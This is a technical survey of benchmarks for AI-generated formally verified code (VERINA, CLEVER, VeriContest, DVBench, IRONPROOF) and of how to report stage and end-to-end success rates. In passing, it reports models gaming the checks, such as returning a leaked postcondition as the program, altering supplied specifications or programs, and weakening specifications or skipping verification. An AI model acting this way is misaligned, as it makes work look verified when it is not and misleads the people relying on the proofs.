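Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* describes a program that has to return the k most common numbers in a list. In [4, 1, 2, 1, 4], both 4 and 1 occur twice, and the specification ranks whichever appears first in the list higher. Aristotle proved that the program's answer for this list, with k = 2, violates the specification. Harmonic thinks the specification is at fault because it handles ties badly.

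A disproof like this helps the benchmark's maintainers, but it doesn't produce a verified program. Aristotle proved 84.7% of the programs correct, or 96.4% of the 166 it had not shown to be faulty.

Gloeckle and colleagues objected to the 96.8% mentioned earlier on the grounds that many of VERINA's specifications give away the program. Ye and colleagues had tried to write specifications that a model couldn't copy into a program, but they did not always succeed. For example, one task is to count the numbers in an array that are below a threshold. Its postcondition contains the whole counting expression, and in one of Gloeckle and colleagues' experiments a model returned that expression as its program.

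The objection doesn't quite fit Harmonic's result, because Aristotle received the programs and wrote only the proofs. Leakage could still have made its proofs easier, but that can't explain them all. One of them shows that an in-place version of selection sort correctly sorts an array.

Leakage is a bigger problem when the model writes the program. In an early run of WybeCoder with GPT-5, the success rate on VERINA was 75.1%, but many programs were thin wrappers around a functional computation. After the researchers banned such wrappers, the rate fell to 51.9%. The drop reflects the greater difficulty of the imperative task rather than errors in the wrapped programs, which had valid proofs.

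WybeCoder's 74.1% also includes disproofs, but of a different kind. WybeCoder writes its own program, so a faulty reference program doesn't affect it. A disproof counts only if it shows that some permitted input has no valid output, so that no program could meet the specification. Claude Opus 4.5 produced such disproofs for 12 tasks. Without them, it solved 128 of the 189 tasks, or 67.7%.

For the translated CLEVER, Gloeckle and colleagues repaired the impossible specifications they found, so the 62.1% consists entirely of proofs. Because of these repairs and the switch to imperative code, this figure isn't directly comparable with the original CLEVER results, in which the best setup proved 8.7% of programs correct.

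Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (May 2026) reported that the company's prover, Aleph, scored 100% on VERINA and that the benchmark's creators had confirmed the score. It did not separate proofs from disproofs. If Harmonic's 23 disproofs are valid, nobody can prove those programs correct, so Aleph's score must also include disproofs unless Aleph was run on a corrected copy of the benchmark.

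*P³* (August 2026) gave agents a specification, had them write the program and its proof, and counted only programs with an accepted proof. With ordinary Lean tools, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 68.8% of VERINA. It solved 74.6% when it planned the program and proof together before writing either. Planning only the program gave 69.8%, so most of the gain came from planning the invariants and the structure of the proof. Gemini 3 Pro gained more from joint planning, rising from 59.3% to 72.0%. If these agents used the original specifications, the highest possible score was 93.7%, because 12 of those specifications are impossible to satisfy.

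### Requiring every stage to pass on the same task

VeriContest has 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, which models solve in Rust with Verus annotations. An answer succeeds end to end only if it meets three conditions:

- The specification passes its checks. Verus has to accept a proof that the generated precondition is equivalent to the reference one, and the postcondition has to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones in the benchmark's tests. People compare the specifications by hand when these methods fail.
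- The code passes every positive test, with a time limit of one second for each.
- Verus accepts the proof without any escape hatches.

Here the proof shows that the code meets the model's own specification, not the reference specification. The guarantee therefore depends on the specification checks, which for postconditions are mostly tests. A model that writes an incomplete postcondition still gets full credit if that postcondition happens to reject all the wrong outputs in the suite.

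The table gives single-attempt results for five of the ten models. For the proof column, each model received the reference specification and program and only had to add the proof.

| Model | Specification | Code | Proof | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.16% | 97.51% | 13.82% | 6.76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.56% | 94.14% | 12.92% | 3.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.24% | 95.43% | 12.52% | 3.58% |
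| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.30% | 93.84% | 13.52% | 3.48% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.40% | 82.50% | 4.57% | 0.20% |

For GPT-5.5, multiplying the first three rates gives 7.7%, close to the actual end-to-end rate of 6.76%. By the same rough calculation, perfect specifications would raise its end-to-end rate to about 13%, and perfect proofs to about 56%. Proofs were therefore the larger obstacle, at least with one attempt and no feedback. The calculation is less accurate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it gives 2.2% but the model solved 3.48% of tasks, probably because problems that are easy to specify are also easier to prove.

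On VeriContest, giving a model the reference specification made its code worse. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of problems from the description alone, 84.49% from the description and specification together, and 77.44% from the specification alone. On VERINA, however, Ye and colleagues found that a specification consistently helped. The difference may come from the languages, since VeriContest uses Verus and VERINA uses Lean. In VeriContest, models often copied the types `int` and `nat` into their programs, but Verus allows these only in specifications and proofs. Lean uses the same number types in programs and specifications, so models can't make this mistake there.

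### How much do extra attempts help?

Xie and colleagues let six models try again on a subset of 200 problems, using the reference specifications and programs. Over ten independent attempts, the share of problems for which GPT-5.5 found a proof rose from 10.5% to 20.5%. The share rose much more when the model could see its failed proof and the error messages from Verus, from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten.

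The gains shrank from 7 percentage points in the second round to 1.5 in the tenth. They also depended on the model. GLM-4.7-Flash stayed at 2.5% in every round, apparently because it couldn't act on the error messages.

Breen and colleagues tested a similar loop in Dafny on LCB-Pro-Dafny, their collection of 250 contest problems with formal specifications. GPT-5.5 produced a verified program for 11.6% of the problems in one attempt, while their agent, AxDafny, did so for 56.4% with up to 20 iterations. AxDafny sends Dafny's error messages back to the model, keeps notes on what has already failed, and checks that the model hasn't weakened the specification or used a construct that skips verification.

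AxDafny improved faster when it had less to write. On DafnyBench, which consists of existing programs with their proof annotations removed, most of the improvement came in the first five iterations. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AxDafny reached 92.7%, compared with 68.5% for a single attempt by the same model. On LCB-Pro-Dafny, where the model also had to write the program, later iterations continued to help.

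Gloeckle and colleagues tracked how WybeCoder's test and proof results changed as it made more calls to a model. On both VERINA and the translated CLEVER, the share of problems for which it had found a program that passed the tests rose quickly and approached 100%, while the share for which it had found a proof rose much more slowly.

Gloeckle and colleagues take the gap as evidence that proving a program correct is much harder than passing tests. That is probably the main reason for the gap, but VERINA has a median of only five positive tests per task, so some programs that passed may have been wrong. A program can also pass its tests when its specification is impossible to meet.

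The proof rate showed no sign of levelling off at the budgets tested. With 32 rounds of revision, the best result on VERINA was about 55%. The 74.1% came from up to 16 separate attempts of 32 rounds each, or up to 512 rounds per task.

Additional attempts help much less without feedback. *Eureka* (November 2026) compares published results on VERINA. General-purpose models proved 10.6% to 19.6% of the tasks in 128 independent attempts. Goedel-Code-Prover, a smaller model trained for this kind of work, reached 68.8% in 32 attempts. Four agent systems that revise their proofs using Lean's messages reached at least 84.7%, although the comparison includes a score that doesn't separate proofs from disproofs.

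### Verified programs that run out of time

Breen and colleagues also compiled AxDafny's verified programs into Python and ran them on the original contest tests. They report the results for easy and medium problems:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Verified | Verified and passed tests | Ran out of time | Ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 100 | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

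AxDafny produced verified programs for 63.5% of these 200 tasks, but 70% of those programs failed the tests, so only 19% of the tasks had a program that was both verified and fast enough to pass.

None of the 89 failures was a wrong answer. This is consistent with the proofs, though a program that runs out of time never gives an answer to check. Since the specifications don't limit time or memory, a model can choose a slow method that is easier to prove correct. Dafny's sets and maps also run slowly when translated to Python. Breen and colleagues replaced some of this code with faster versions, but the counts don't show how many of the remaining failures the translator caused.

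These failures are less worrying than those in VCG, where the model wrote its own specifications and a failed test could mean that it had specified the wrong task. In LCB-Pro-Dafny the specification is fixed, and the tests mainly add information about speed, which still matters because a program that is too slow fails in a contest.

### A composite score

In VeriBench, the agent starts with a working Python program and has to translate it into Lean, state theorems about how it should behave and prove them. The benchmark has 884 tasks, and the main results cover 176 reference files from its core set.

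The composite is a geometric mean of five factors, each between 0 and 1:

$$S=(T\cdot V\cdot C\cdot D_1\cdot D_2)^{1/5}.$$

- T is the share of generated Lean files that type-check.
- V is the average share of the agent's own theorems that it proves without `sorry`.
- C measures how well the agent's theorems cover those in the reference file, as judged by a language model.
- D₁ is the share of reference files whose programs pass their tests.
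- D₂ is the average share of theorems in the reference files that have complete proofs.

An ordinary average would let perfect type-checking make up for irrelevant theorems. With a geometric mean, one factor of zero makes the whole score zero. Halving one of the five factors, however, lowers the composite score by only 13%.

D₁ and D₂ describe the benchmark rather than the agent, so Miranda and colleagues also report the geometric mean of T, V and C alone. They treat this as the main measure of an agent's skill.

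| Agent | T | V | C | Agent factors only | All five factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 1.000 | 0.237 | 0.102 | 0.289 | 0.417 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 1.000 | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.224 | 0.358 |
| Sonnet 4.6, single call | 0.310 | 0.282 | 0.105 | 0.209 | 0.344 |
| Leanstral v2 | 0.292 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.103 | 0.225 |

Codex could have received its composite score of 0.417 without completing a single task, because these scores average each factor over all the tasks before multiplying. Suppose that on one task an agent proves all its theorems but they have nothing to do with the reference (V = 1, C = 0). On another, its theorems match the reference perfectly but it proves none of them (V = 0, C = 1). Both files type-check. Each task on its own scores zero, but V and C both average 0.5, which gives an agent score of 0.63. Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that averaging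 first gives a different result, and they also publish the scores for individual tasks.

Even on a single task, the agent may not have proved the theorems that cover the reference. V and C can't show this because they measure proof and coverage separately. The score also doesn't include a test of the agent's program. The researchers dropped such tests because correct programs often failed them when the agent had chosen different names or types.

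Low coverage was the main weakness, and coverage is also the hardest factor to measure. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is a potential problem because two of the agents in the table use the same model. To test whether a language model can act as a judge, the researchers compared a different model with five human raters. The correlation was 0.61, but only about 0.38 for rankings. The evidence for low coverage is still reasonably good because all four agents scored about 0.1 or less, but small differences between their scores mean little.

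### Which gaps have closed?

Proving a supplied program correct against a supplied specification is no longer a serious obstacle on these benchmarks. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026) reports that agents proved every theorem in VeriContest. The median proof took three minutes and cost about a dollar. GPT-5.5, released in April, had scored 13.82% in single attempts. The agents worked in Lean instead of Verus and could revise their proofs using Lean's error messages, so newer models account for only part of the improvement.

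No Lean proofs of these theorems existed beforehand, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result, although the benchmark's public Verus proofs could have suggested ideas. The most expensive models weren't always necessary. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proved the fifty hardest theorems on a low-effort setting.

Scores have also risen on VeriSoftBench, which takes its proof tasks from real software projects. In May 2026, Logical Intelligence listed 94% for Aleph and 69% for Aristotle on 100 of these tasks. In October, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reported that an agent using Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 under the benchmark's rules, with eight attempts at each. It solved 89 under a stricter check that rejects proofs using certain extra axioms. The other 11 proofs may still be correct, since an extra axiom may only state, for example,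 that Lean's compiler evaluates a calculation correctly.

Results are still much lower when the model also has to write the specification for a hard problem. On the LeetCode problems that Vempaty and colleagues took from VeriContest, Claude Opus 4.7 had an end-to-end success rate of 1.88% with one attempt. VCG, which used the same model but allowed repairs, reached 7.8% by November. Newer models might do better. Claude Opus 4.6 had already written a valid specification and a proved program for nearly every task in CLEVER, where the problems are easier.

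Project size is a separate difficulty. *Vero* (August 2026) asks agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 Lean projects, each with several modules. The best setup completed 27. Every setup failed on the same ten, even in a second version of the benchmark. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of organising a whole project, not to a lack of skill at individual proofs.

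## How should compilation, proof and end-to-end rates be reported together?

A benchmark report should count the tasks that passed every stage, because that number can't be calculated from the separate rates for each stage. It should also state which tasks are in the denominator and how uncertain a small count is. Each of these can greatly change the headline result.

### Why stage rates leave the end-to-end rate open

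Suppose a model passes one stage on a share a of the tasks and another stage on a share b. The share j on which it passes both satisfies

$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\;j\;\le\;\min(a,b).$$

The upper limit holds because every task that passes both stages also passes each one. The lower limit holds because a share 1 − a of tasks fails one stage and a share 1 − b fails the other, so even if no task fails both, a share a + b − 1 passes both. With rates of 60% and 70%, the joint rate can be anywhere from 30% to 60%. If success at the two stages were independent, the joint rate would be the product, 42%.

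These limits are more informative when the rates are high. On CLEVER's 161 tasks, Claude 3.7 with COPRA wrote 131 specifications that compiled and 105 programs that compiled and passed their tests, so at least 131 + 105 − 161 = 75 tasks had both. But it proved only 2 specifications equivalent to the reference and 14 programs correct, so at most 2 tasks had both proofs.

The actual number was 1. Thakur and colleagues attribute such low totals largely to mismatch, meaning that tasks with easy equivalence proofs tend to have hard correctness proofs. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of joint successes would be

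$$161\times\frac{2}{161}\times\frac{14}{161}\approx 0.17.$$

With only two equivalence proofs, no result could have shown that the stages worked against each other. Such a mismatch would produce fewer joint successes than expected from unrelated stages, but the one observed is more than expected. Even zero joint successes wouldn't have supported mismatch, since unrelated stages would produce zero about 83% of the time.

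The same calculation for all six setups gives a total of 0.4 expected joint successes, and the actual total was 5. This is weak evidence of a positive association, because all five successes were on the task of adding two integers, and one very easy task is enough to produce this pattern.

Results from newer agents are a better test because the counts are larger. In the audit by Sosso and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had an accepted specification for 65 of the 80 tasks with a sound reference (81.3%). It proved programs correct for 70 of the 78 tasks that were also feasible (89.7%). Multiplying these rates gives 72.9%, and the actual joint rate on the 78 tasks was 75.6%, so there is no sign of mismatch here.

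### Multiplying stage rates in VeriContest

Multiplying GPT-5.5's three stage rates on VeriContest gives 7.7%, close to its end-to-end rate of 6.76%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the product is 3.3% and the end-to-end rate is 3.58%. Both products lie within the 95% intervals that Xie and colleagues give for the end-to-end rates (5.3–8.3% for GPT-5.5 and 2.5–4.8% for Claude Opus 4.7).

The rates come from separate experiments with different inputs, so they don't show that the three stages succeed or fail independently. In the proof experiment, the model had to leave the supplied specification and program unchanged, and 36% of GPT-5.5's failures were answers that altered one or the other. This kind of failure can't happen in the end-to-end experiment, where the model writes everything itself and can choose a program that is easy to prove correct.

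Other differences make the end-to-end task harder. The model has to write the specification, code and proof in a single answer, and one syntax error in any of them can make the whole file fail. The opposing effects may roughly cancel out, which would make the close agreement partly a coincidence. The limits given above also don't strictly apply to VeriContest, because they assume that both stage rates and the joint rate describe the same set of answers.

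The agreement also fails for some groups of problems. On the 158 easiest Codeforces problems, GPT-5.5's stage rates predict about 24 end-to-end successes, but it had 14. On the other 848 problems, the same calculation by difficulty level predicts about 54, and it had 54. Almost the whole shortfall therefore comes from the easiest Codeforces problems, which the overall rates don't show.

### Publishing the overlaps

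A benchmark for chip design shows how to report several criteria together. Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DVBench*, asked agents to write testbenches, programs that feed inputs to a simulated circuit and check its outputs. Each testbench contains a reference model, which predicts what the circuit should do. No formal proof is involved, but a task counts as a success only if the testbench meets five criteria. The best agent was Codex with GPT-6 Astra:

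| Criterion | Tasks passed, of 95 |
|---|---|
| The testbench compiles | 95 (100%) |
| It accepts the correct circuit | 90 (94.7%) |
| Its reference model makes no wrong predictions | 67 (70.5%) |
| It detects all ten faulty versions of the circuit | 53 (55.8%) |
| It reaches 90% on each of four coverage measures | 35 (36.8%) |
| All five | 20 (21.1%) |

The compilation rate alone would show a perfect score. The five separate rates are much more informative, but they still allow anywhere from 0 to 35 end-to-end successes. If the criteria were independent, the rates would imply 13 successes, well below the actual 20, so the agent tended to meet several criteria on the same tasks.

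Qian and colleagues also give some of the overlaps. Among the 35 tasks with enough coverage, 29 had a reference model with no wrong predictions and 25 had all ten faults detected. Therefore, between 19 (29 + 25 − 35) and 25 tasks met all three criteria. Without these two overlap counts, the possible range would be 0 to 35.

### The choice of denominator

A rate is unconditional if its denominator includes every attempt, and conditional if it includes only attempts that passed an earlier stage. VCG, the pipeline built by Vempaty and colleagues, made 6,870 attempts on VeriContest. Of these, 1,545 produced fully verified programs, and 1,316 of those programs passed the hidden tests. It would be correct to report either a conditional rate of 85% of verified programs or an unconditional rate of 19% of all attempts.

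The 85% tells someone who has just received a verified program how likely it is to pass. Someone deciding whether to use VCG also needs to know how often it produces one. Giving up on hard tasks can improve a system's conditional rate but not its unconditional rate.

Conditional rates from a single run have a useful property, which is that they multiply exactly. Of the 1,316 programs, 535 also passed the checks on their specifications, so

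$$\frac{1545}{6870}\times\frac{1316}{1545}\times\frac{535}{1316}=22.5\%\times 85.2\%\times 40.7\%=7.8\%.$$

Unlike the products for VeriContest above, this does not assume independence. It also shows where attempts failed. Most did not produce a fully verified program, and more than half of the programs that passed the tests then failed the specification checks.

The choice of denominator can matter even more when a tool can't handle many of its inputs. Blain (2026), in *IRONPROOF*, describes a tool that translates programs from COBOL, an old language still common in banking, into Python. An SMT solver then checks whether the two versions can ever produce different outputs. The solver proved 606 translations equivalent to the originals, which gives very different rates depending on the programs counted:

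| Programs counted | Number | Proved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs | 2,345 | 606 | 25.8% |
| Those with at least one output the tool can check | 782 | 606 | 77.5% |
| Those on which the tool also finished its check | 707 | 606 | 85.7% |
| Checkable programs that Blain wrote or generated | 491 | 453 | 92.3% |
| Checkable programs by other people | 291 | 153 | 52.6% |
| All programs by other people | 1,845 | 153 | 8.3% |

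Blain uses 77.5% as the overall headline rate instead of 85.7%, because the higher figure leaves out 75 programs on which the tool failed. If a benchmark excludes such failures, a bug that crashes the tool on a difficult program can raise the score.

The split by author is more informative than either figure. The 77.5% is an average of 92.3% for Blain's own programs, which make up 63% of the total, and 52.6% for other people's. Adding more of Blain's programs would push the average toward 92% without any change to the tool, so Blain gives 52.6% as the figure for code written by others. For someone with a collection of COBOL programs to translate, 8.3% may be a better guide, because most programs by other people use files, databases or loops that the tool can't check.

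The 2,345 programs already exclude 440 from one compiler's test suite, which Blain left out because they use features the tool can't handle, and about 390 from a US government test suite, which the tool couldn't read. If the tool could have proved none of these, including them would lower the overall rate from 25.8% to about 19%.

VeriContest has a similar restriction. Xie and colleagues tried to write verified solutions for 1,360 problems and dropped the 354 that they couldn't finish within their time limit. The most common reason was the difficulty of proving that a greedy or dynamic programming solution gives the best possible answer. GPT-5.5's 6.76% is unconditional within the benchmark, but the benchmark includes only problems for which a solution had already been verified.

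### How uncertain is one success in 161?

The best 2025 result on CLEVER, 1 task in 161, is a rate of 0.6%. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of similar ones, we can ask which underlying success rates are compatible with this result. The exact 95% interval runs from a rate so low that one or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%, to a rate so high that one or fewer would have that probability:

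$$1-(1-p_{\text{low}})^{161}=0.025,$$

$$(1-p_{\text{high}})^{161}+161\,p_{\text{high}}(1-p_{\text{high}})^{160}=0.025.$$

The solutions are about 0.02% and 3.4%. For GPT-4o without COPRA, which solved no tasks, the interval is 0 to 2.3%. These ranges largely overlap, so the end-to-end scores give no reason to prefer either setup. Claude Opus 4.6's 59 successes in 2026 give an interval of about 29% to 45%, far above both.

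The method for calculating confidence intervals matters when counts are this small. Xie and colleagues used a bootstrap, drawing 20,000 simulated success counts at the observed rate and taking the middle 95%. This works well for GPT-5.5's 68 successes, but Qwen 3.6 had only two successes in 1,006 problems. Its bootstrap interval is 0.0–0.5%, while the exact interval is about 0.02–0.7%. With no successes at all, every simulated count would be zero, so the bootstrap interval would have zero width even though the true rate would still be uncertain.

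None of these intervals accounts for faulty reference specifications or variation between runs. Even a tool that uses no language model can give different results from run to run. Blain found that an earlier version of IRONPROOF proved 586, 587 and 588 of the same programs in three runs, because Python processed some data in a different order each time.

When two models attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task is better than checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. Xie and colleagues use McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that exactly one of the two models solved. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solved any such task. GPT-5.5's end-to-end lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.76% against 3.48%, is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00007). Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on proofs, 13.82% against 12.92%, could easily be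 due to chance (p = 0.45).

In DVBench, Codex solved 20 tasks with GPT-6 Astra and 19 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Even if Astra solved all of Sol's 19 tasks and one more, McNemar's test would give no evidence of a difference, because their results would differ on only one task.

### Composite scores and strict criteria

A low end-to-end rate can hide differences between models, which is the best argument for a composite score such as VeriBench's. Five of CLEVER's six original setups had the same end-to-end score, although the number of programs they proved correct ranged from 3 to 14. A score that gave credit for each stage would have distinguished them.

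A composite score can give a lot of credit for unfinished work. In DVBench, testbenches written by the model GLM 5.3 compiled on 71.6% of tasks when it ran in the Claude Code agent framework, but on only 14.7% in OpenCode. The geometric mean of the benchmark's five criteria is 0.27 for Claude Code and 0.12 for OpenCode. Claude Code would therefore score more than twice as high on this composite, even though the model completed four tasks there and five in OpenCode.

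The composite suggests that GLM 5.3 makes more partial progress in Claude Code, which would be useful to someone improving the agents but is of little use to an engineer who needs a finished testbench. The separate rates are more useful to both, because they show which criteria the agents failed.

A strict criterion also has problems, because the result depends on where the threshold is set. GPT-6 Astra in Codex detected 85.8% of the faulty circuits on average but detected all ten on only 55.8% of tasks, and detecting nine counts the same as detecting none. On one memory-controller task, its testbench detected all ten but failed because the reference model assumed the wrong default setting while the memory was idle. A single faulty requirement can also make good work fail on many tasks, as happened with CLEVER's reference specifications.

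On balance, reports should lead with the strict end-to-end rate, since people usually want a program that meets every requirement, and give the counts for each stage next to it. A composite score adds little to these figures, and a report that includes one should also give its components.

### A reporting template

The table below applies these points to three published results: Claude 3.7 with COPRA on the original CLEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 in the CLEVER audit, and GPT-5.5 on VeriContest. The percentages in the end-to-end row are 95% intervals.

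| What to report | CLEVER, 2025 | CLEVER audit, 2026 | VeriContest, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Specification proved equivalent to the reference; program proved against the reference | Same | Specification passes its checks; code passes tests; proof is against the model's own specification |
| Specifications that match the reference | 2 of 161 | 67 of 161, two of them vacuous | 575 of 1,006, mostly checked by tests |
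| Programs that pass tests | 105 of 161 | Not reported | 981 of 1,006 |
| Accepted proofs | 14 of 161 | 104 of 161 | 139 of 1,006, for supplied programs |
| End-to-end successes | 1 of 161 (0.02–3.4%) | 59 of 161 (29–45%) | 68 of 1,006 (5.3–8.3%) |
| Test results against proof results | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Attempt budget | 600 seconds per task, with retries | One hour per step; up to three specification runs | One attempt, no feedback |
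| Escape hatches excluded | `sorry`; added axioms not mentioned | Same | `assume`, `admit` and two others |
| Result on an audited subset | Not reported | 59 of 78 | Not reported; 132 specifications corrected before release |

The criterion comes first because the same word can refer to different requirements, as "proof" does in this table. The stage counts should also come from the same run as the end-to-end count where possible, though VeriContest's do not.

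Vempaty and colleagues ask anyone who publishes verified programs to report at least one check besides the verifier's acceptance rate. This can be a check of whether the proof refers to the specification or of whether the specification captures the requirement, though they prefer both. The second check is more important, because a proof can refer to a specification that is almost empty.

The report should also state what each proof covers. Of IRONPROOF's 606 proofs, 540 are about programs that take no input. Such a program always performs the same calculation, so running it once would test everything it can do. Only 14 cover a range of inputs that affect a proved output, which is where a proof has its main advantage over a test.

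The choice of tasks for the audited subset can favor the model. Claude's 89% on the 66 tasks without any reported problem is somewhat too high, as explained earlier. The 78 feasible tasks with a sound reference are a fairer denominator. Claude scored 76% on them, and this should be reported alongside its score on all 161 tasks.

None of the three results includes a table of tests against proofs, although it would be cheap to produce. The figures from Vempaty and colleagues are enough to construct one for the Dafny pipeline they reproduced on HumanEval:

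| | Passes tests | Fails tests | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepts | 1,519 | 106 | 0 |
| Dafny rejects | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Dafny accepted the 106 programs in the top row, but tests showed they were wrong. The bottom row should contain programs that may be correct but have no accepted proof. The pipeline doesn't identify these because it tests only programs that Dafny accepts. This gap matters little here because Dafny rejected only 15 of 1,640 samples. On CLEVER, 105 programs passed their tests and only 14 had a proof, so the bottom row would contain most of the programs.

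In August 2026, Blain ran 49 programs that other people had written and whose translations IRONPROOF had proved equivalent, and compared the results with those of a real COBOL compiler. At least one value differed for 24 of the programs, mainly because COBOL cuts off digits that don't fit in a variable, while IRONPROOF's model of COBOL lets numbers grow without limit. Blain has not repeated the comparison on the current version, so the share may have changed.

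The simplest way to fill the gaps in a summary is to publish the result of every criterion for every task. Qian and colleagues did this for all 13 setups they tested, a total of 1,235 records. Sosso and colleagues also published results for each task. With such records, readers can count any combination of criteria, choose their own denominator and compare two models task by task.
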